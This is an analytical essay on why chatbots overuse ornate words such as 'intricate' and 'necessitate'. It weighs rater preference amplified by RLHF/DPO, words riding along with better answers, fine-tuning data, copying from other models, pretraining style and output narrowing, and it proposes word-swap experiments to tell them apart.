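Outsiders have confirmed only that the words became frequent. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) with a plot of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in GPT models' answers over time. The models on Arena had no instruction to avoid mentioning these creatures.

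In the LessWrong post's small test, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were each asked ten times what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and none of them mentioned goblins. The author took this as evidence against an effect of preference training, and leaned slightly toward thinking that coding personas bring the habit out. But the test is too weak to count against OpenAI's explanation, because ten answers without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, and the test did not use the Nerdy prompt.

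### An audit for "intricate"

Comparable audits of ornate words by OpenAI or any other large developer are hard to find. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI describes a way to detect misbehavior from how users respond. This method might catch a word that annoys people, but it could easily miss one that they accept in each answer and tire of only over weeks.

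The goblin case makes it more believable that a reward could favor "intricate" without developers noticing. Developers often reward answers for being clear or expert, and such a reward could favor scholarly words as the Nerdy reward favored creatures. But the Nerdy reward belonged to one feature at one company, while models from several companies overuse ornate words. Rewards could explain this shared habit only if the companies used similar ones or trained on text from one another's models. Some habits differ by company. Druck reports that Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons at 82 times the human rate and that Gemini uses intensifiers at 13 times the human rate. A reward or dataset particular to one developer is a more plausible explanation for these habits.

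A company could run the same audit on "intricate" with answers it already has. It would compare the scores of answers to the same task with and without the word, controlling for length, and report the average difference as well as its direction. Swapping the word in those answers and scoring them again would then show whether the word itself raised the score.

The remaining step is to train without the bonus. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge's traits pass to a model through the judge's scores, and its design could be adapted for this. It splits the reward into a part that two judges share and a part on which they differ, and trains models with the second part multiplied by a chosen factor. For "intricate", the second part would be the bonus for the word, and setting the factor to zero would remove it and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

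## How much a weak preference can explain

Preference training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often a model uses a word. With a common setting of beta, a rater preference of 52.4% could make a word up to 2.6 times as common, and a preference of about 57% could make it 16 times as common. Both figures assume ideal training, and actual training can fall far short of that.

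### From a reward gap to a word's frequency

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, write the goal of RLHF as a reward minus a penalty:

J = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far π has moved. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π writes, so each answer y contributes a net value of

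r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

In the best possible model, this net value is the same for every answer. If it weren't, training could still gain by moving a little probability from an answer with a low net value to one with a high net value. Setting the net value equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum.

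If two answers differ only in that one has "necessitate" where the other has "require", Z(x) cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. If the reward is higher by d for the answer with "necessitate", ideal training multiplies the odds of that word over "require" by exp(d/β).

With a beta of 0.1, this is the same as raising the raters' odds to the tenth power. Raters who choose a word 60% of the time have odds of 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. A modest preference could therefore make a rare word about 58 times as common.

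### What a preference of 52.4% could produce

The preference in Juzek and Ward's second experiment, which may have been due to chance, gives a gap of about 0.096. If one word caused the whole gap, ideal training with a beta of 0.1 would make that word 2.6 times as common. If five words shared the gap equally, each would become only 1.2 times as common.

The uncertainty in the estimate grows in the same way. The 95% confidence interval for the preference ran from about 49% to 55.5%. With a beta of 0.1, that range corresponds to anything from a fall of a third to a ninefold increase.

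In Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama models, "necessitate" rose from 0.6 to 9.6 uses per million words, about 16-fold. A gap of 0.096 would produce this increase if beta were about 0.035. A beta of 0.1 would also be enough if training ran for about three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, because the multipliers would compound (2.6 × 2.6 × 2.6 ≈ 18).

The table uses the same calculation in reverse to show how often raters would have to choose an answer because of one word to produce the increases that Juzek and Ward found.

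| Word | Increase | Beta 0.1, one round | Beta 0.05, one round | Beta 0.1, three compounding rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "necessitate" | 16-fold | 56.9% | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| "underscore" | 29-fold | 58.4% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| "nuanced" | 84-fold | 60.9% | 55.5% | 53.7% |

These figures are correct only if preference training caused the whole increase. If supervised fine-tuning had already made "necessitate" four times as common, raters would need to prefer it only 53.4% of the time with a beta of 0.1 and one round.

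Some of the increases are also poorly measured. At 0.6 uses per million words in a corpus of 2.3 million, the base model used "necessitate" only once or twice, so the true increase could be as small as 2.5-fold. A preference of 52.4% could just about explain that. The 17-fold increase in "secondly" is more reliable because the base model used the word at least ten times, but "secondly" is not ornate.

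"Nuanced" is a problem for the explanation at any setting. Participants preferred abstracts containing the word only 46.6% of the time. If that reflected their opinion of the word, training with a beta of 0.1 should have cut its use to about a quarter of its earlier level.

### Beta and the number of rounds in Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a beta of 0.1 and six rounds of post-training. That seems more than enough to explain the overuse of "necessitate", which would take three compounding rounds.

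However, the rounds do not compound as the calculation assumes. The paper describes supervised fine-tuning as starting from the pre-trained model, not from the previous round's chat model. Earlier rounds influence later ones through text, because Meta used its latest models to write many of the new fine-tuning examples.

Suppose that half of the relevant examples come from the latest model, the other half use "necessitate" at its original rate, and each round of preference training multiplies the word's use by 2.6. The word becomes 2.6 times as common after the first round. Fine-tuning on the mixture then starts the second round at 1.8 times the original rate, and preference training raises that to 4.7. The word reaches 16 times its original rate after five rounds instead of three.

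Choosing fine-tuning examples by reward score also amplifies the preference somewhat. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. If a rare word adds 0.1 to scores that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 10 answers will contain it about 1.3 times as often as an average answer, and the best of 30 about 1.5 times as often.

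Other parts of the recipe could weaken the effect of raters' taste or hide its source. Meta discarded the closest comparisons, as HelpSteer2's developers did, and a preference for one word should matter most in those comparisons. Raters could also edit the winning answer, adding or removing words directly. Meta's version of DPO included an extra term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen answers. A word common in both the chosen and the rejected answers could become more frequent through this term even if no rater preferred it.

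The paper covers Llama 3 and 3.1. Meta may have trained Llama 3.2-3B, the model in Juzek and Ward's comparison, differently.

### How far training falls short of the ideal

The formula describes the best possible model, and developers stop training long before they reach it. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that the word gets the same bonus in every sentence.

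Tülu 3 allows a rough check. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Tülu 3's version of DPO uses a beta of 5 and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. For a 300-token answer, the effective beta is therefore 5/300, or about 0.017, which gives a much weaker penalty than a beta of 0.1.

In Tülu 3's preference data, the judge's odds ratio for "rather than" was 1.09. Raising this to the power of 60 (300/5) gives a multiplier of about 176, so a phrase that appeared in 1% of answers before training should appear in 64% afterward. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no increase. Either the 1.09 did not reflect a preference for the phrase itself, or training stopped very far from the ideal, or both.

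This makes the formula a poor basis for claiming that a weak preference explains the overuse of a particular word. Some researchers use a beta of 0.01, and at that value ideal training would turn a preference of 52.4% into a nearly 15,000-fold increase. Because the formula can give a 1.2-fold or a 15,000-fold increase for the same preference, it is compatible with almost any observed frequency. It can show that a weak preference might be enough, but measuring how much a given training run amplifies one requires an experiment.

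### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran such an experiment on formatting. They removed every answer that contained bold text or lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the remaining 71,600 preference pairs. They then trained other reward models on the same data plus a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting.

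The test used 200 pairs of answers for each format, identical except for the formatting. The first reward model preferred the version with a list in 51% of pairs. Adding about 100 biased pairs (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 500 biased pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

The training data contained no bold text, so the reward model may have inherited its initial 57.5% preference for bold from the version of Llama 3 it was built from, which already used bold heavily. With only 200 pairs, however, the figure is just two standard errors above an even split.

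The biased pairs showed a much clearer preference than real comparisons would show for a word, because the formatted answer won every time and little else differed between the two answers. Suppose raters choose the answer containing a word 52.4% of the time. In 1,000 pairs where only one answer contains the word, that answer wins 524 times and loses 476, a surplus of 48 wins. A surplus of 500 would take over 10,000 such pairs. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a consistent preference from very few examples, but not that it would learn a weak and noisy one as easily.

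Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then trained chat models against the biased reward models. Offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, made the model use more bold text and lists. For iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three batches, collected new answers after each batch, and made the latest model the new starting point. This increased formatting considerably more than offline DPO did. After the first batch of 20,000 pairs, the model used about as much formatting as the offline model did after 60,000, and later batches raised it further.

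The amplification formula predicts this pattern, because beta and the starting model set a limit that can be raised by changing the starting model but not by adding data. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that the effect compounds over rounds, although the iterative model also learned from its own latest answers, which may have contributed.

Even so, the trained models stayed far from the extremes the formula allows. Fewer than about 30% of their answers contained bold text, although the reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of the test pairs.

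### Words that accompany better answers

A word can become more common even if raters and reward models dislike it. Hahm and colleagues showed this with the word "AI". They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that when a prompt contained "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the rankings for preference training.

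Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet after training with either RLHF or DPO, the share of answers that contained "AI" rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs.

The researchers then removed the bias from the reward model as well, by using four reward models from other groups that all scored answers lower for mentioning AI. They had the chat model, with no further training, write up to 16 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. The word still became more common as the number of answers grew, because the answers that contained it were better in other ways.

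A weaker link between the word and quality produced a smaller effect. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than those without it, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without it were about equally good, the word's share did not rise.

Soubki and colleagues called this process trait hitchhiking, and here it occurs in a full-sized language model. It means that preference training could be responsible for the overuse of "intricate" even if a word-swap test found no preference for the word among raters or in the reward model.

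The link in this experiment was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise naturally. One could arise, for example, if the stronger of two compared models also writes "intricate" more often. To check for such a link in one model's answers, an experimenter could collect many of its answers to the same prompts, replace "intricate" with a plain word, and ask raters whether the answers that originally contained it are still better than the rest.

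The effect was also much smaller in models that had not learned to link the word with quality. When the researchers trained two such models against a reward model with the bias, the word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The second was built on Llama 3.2-3B, the base model that Juzek and Ward studied.

Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new judgments on the trained model's answers, retrained the reward model, and started again from the original chat model. By the fifth round, use of the word "AI" grew much more slowly because almost every new answer contained it, so the new comparisons no longer favored it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly. Collecting fresh judgments may therefore help a developer limit a habit that earlier rounds created, especially if each round restarts from the same model.

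### What comparisons of base and instruct models add

Comparing base models with finished instruct models can show how much word use changes and what kinds of words are involved, but it cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning.

In Juzek and Ward's Llama 2 test, the per-word entropy of ChatGPT's abstracts was 0.75 lower in the chat model than in the base model. The entropy of human abstracts fell about three-quarters as much, so most of the drop occurs because the chat model predicts any abstract more confidently. Only about a quarter of it is specific to ChatGPT's style.

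The measure is also ambiguous. The formula in the paper weights each log-probability by the probability itself, which gives the spread of a model's predictions, not the probability it assigned to the words that actually came next. If the calculation followed the formula, a low value would not mean that the chat model assigned "delve" a high probability.

Llama 2's training makes the two stages even harder to separate. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had its largest model write several answers to each prompt, selected the best, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on them. The 7-billion-parameter model in the test therefore learned partly by imitating another model's answers, which had been selected partly by preference.

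The later comparisons link the change more firmly to vocabulary. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Llama 3.2's instruct version used significantly more than the base version, and 813 of them were also more common in the instruct version's output than in the human abstracts. So the instruct model was moving away from human usage on these words rather than correcting a shortage of them.

Juzek and colleagues found more mixed results across six model families. The instruct model was closer to human usage than the base model in five of the six when they compared all words, but the result reversed in four when they compared only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Post-training seems to make models' grammar more humanlike but their use of the words that readers notice less so.

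Their method may exaggerate some of these differences, because every model chose its most probable next token. Suppose that a base model gives "crucial" a probability of 45% in some context and "important" 55%, and that training reverses the two. The model's use of "crucial" in that context would jump from never to always, although its probability rose by only ten points. A chatbot that samples words in proportion to their probabilities would show a much smaller change.

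Researchers could use open models with published intermediate versions to separate the effects of the training stages, but these models may lack the habit being studied. Peng and colleagues counted the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction in 12 versions of open models from five families. It appeared 0 to 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text and 2.38 to 8.68 in commercial models. If an open model barely has a habit, following that model through training can't show at which stage the commercial models acquired it.

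### What a null result would mean

A word-swap test that found no preference for "intricate" would be evidence against the claim that raters like the word. The strength of that evidence would depend on how much amplification one assumes.

Greater amplification would make the hypothesis harder to refute, because a weaker preference would be enough to explain the overuse. With one round and a beta of 0.1, raters would need to prefer "necessitate" 56.9% of the time. An even split among 400 independent ratings of answers with and without the word would be about 45 times more likely if raters were indifferent than if they had this preference. But if three compounding rounds reduced the required preference to 52.3%, the same split would be only 1.5 times more likely under indifference. Reliably detecting a preference of 52.3% takes about 3,700 ratings. With six compounding rounds, the required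 preference would be 51.1%, and detecting it would take about 15,000 ratings.

If a precise measurement found no preference for the word, the rival explanations as a group would become more likely. It would not favor one of them over another, because none depends on raters liking or disliking the word. The table gives the expected results for each explanation.

| Explanation | Word-swap test with people | Word-swap test on a reward model | Effect of a precise null with people |
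|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the word | ornate version wins more than half | positive gap | counts against it |
| The word accompanies better answers | no preference needed | positive gap or none | leaves it standing |
| Fine-tuning examples contain the word | no preference needed | gap possible if the reward model began as a chat model | leaves it standing |
| The model learned from other models' text | no preference needed | gap possible, especially with LLM judges | leaves it standing, and supports it if LLM judges do prefer the word |
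| Formal writing in the pretraining data | no preference needed | gap only if the base model's associations carry over | leaves it standing |
| A general narrowing of output | no preference needed | no gap needed | leaves it standing |

To support one of these rivals, an experimenter would need a result that the others do not predict.

### Fine-tuning examples and other models' text

If fine-tuning examples are the source, a word should become more common during supervised fine-tuning, and replacing it in the examples should prevent this. Some evidence suggests that other habits come from this stage. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked behaviors that Tülu 3 had learned from its fine-tuning data. Later training stages strengthened some of these behaviors and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

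Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found something similar with single-word answers. Asked to pick any word, 105 language models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also had the models name a tree, a tool and members of many other categories. In three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning moved models the most toward the answers that most models give, and later stages changed little. "Serendipity" is arguably an ornate word, but a model that picks it on request may not use it more often in ordinary prose.

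Even a clear jump in a word's frequency during fine-tuning would not rule out the influence of raters. In Llama 3, a reward model trained on human judgments chose many of the fine-tuning examples, so the raters' preference could have entered the model through those examples before DPO began. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the word was equally common in the selected and rejected answers.

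Text from other models is a special case of this explanation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the fine-tuning data for the instruct version of Olmo 3 includes answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A newer model could learn "delve" from such answers, as GPT-5.5 may have learned "goblin" from its predecessors.

This explanation predicts that a model will overuse the same words as the models that supplied its training examples. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different chat models' answers to the same prompts, then checking whether each copy overuses the same words as the chat model it was trained on. Copying can spread overuse from one model to another but can't explain how it began, and the same is true of LLM judges' preference for chat-model style.

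### Formal writing in the pretraining data

Pretraining data could be the source of the overuse even though the overused words are rare in it overall. A model asked for polished prose may imitate only the most polished part of its training text, where "intricate" could be common. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the habit of correcting oneself for emphasis, suggests that the habit may come from web copywriting and motivational posts. It describes this as plausible but unmeasured, and calls its own attribution of the habit to RLHF "inferential".

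Juzek and Ward's corpus checks do not rule this out for ornate words, because they included no collection of marketing copy or admissions essays. A search of such texts would show whether people writing in these genres use "intricate" as often as chatbots do.

The Llama comparison counts against the simplest version of the explanation. The base and instruct models continued the same scientific abstracts, but the instruct model used "necessitate" 16 times as often, so post-training must have changed how the model writes in that genre. It may have taught the model to use a more formal style everywhere, while the particular words came from pretraining.

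This version predicts that a base model would use more of the overused words after the opening of a polished, chatbot-like answer than after a plain opening, even if the polished opening contained none of them. The amplification formula would then apply to the style as a whole. Raters who liked formal answers could raise the frequency of "intricate" without noticing the word, and a word-swap test would not detect the preference because both versions would be formal.

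### A general narrowing of output

Post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied, and this alone could make some words more common. If several words would fit and the model increasingly uses the most probable one, that word appears more often and its synonyms less often, even if no rater prefers it.

In Parikh's results, the most common answer in each category accounted for 63% of all answers on average. That share would have been 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often people use each word. One favorite, "serendipity", ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 words the models picked, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the favorites.

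Researchers disagree about when narrowing occurs. In Parikh's data, most of it occurs during supervised fine-tuning, and he notes that two other studies of open models found the same. He also cites a study by Liu, which used a different measure and traced it to preference training.

Like typicality bias, narrowing favors words that are already likely. It could explain "suggest", which base models already overuse, better than "necessitate". If "necessitate" was rarely the base model's first choice, narrowing should have made it rarer still.

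An experimenter could test this by finding where the instruct model writes "necessitate" and looking up the base model's next-word probabilities at those points. "Necessitate" should already rank near the top there if narrowing explains its overuse. If it ranks far down, something else in training must have raised its probability.
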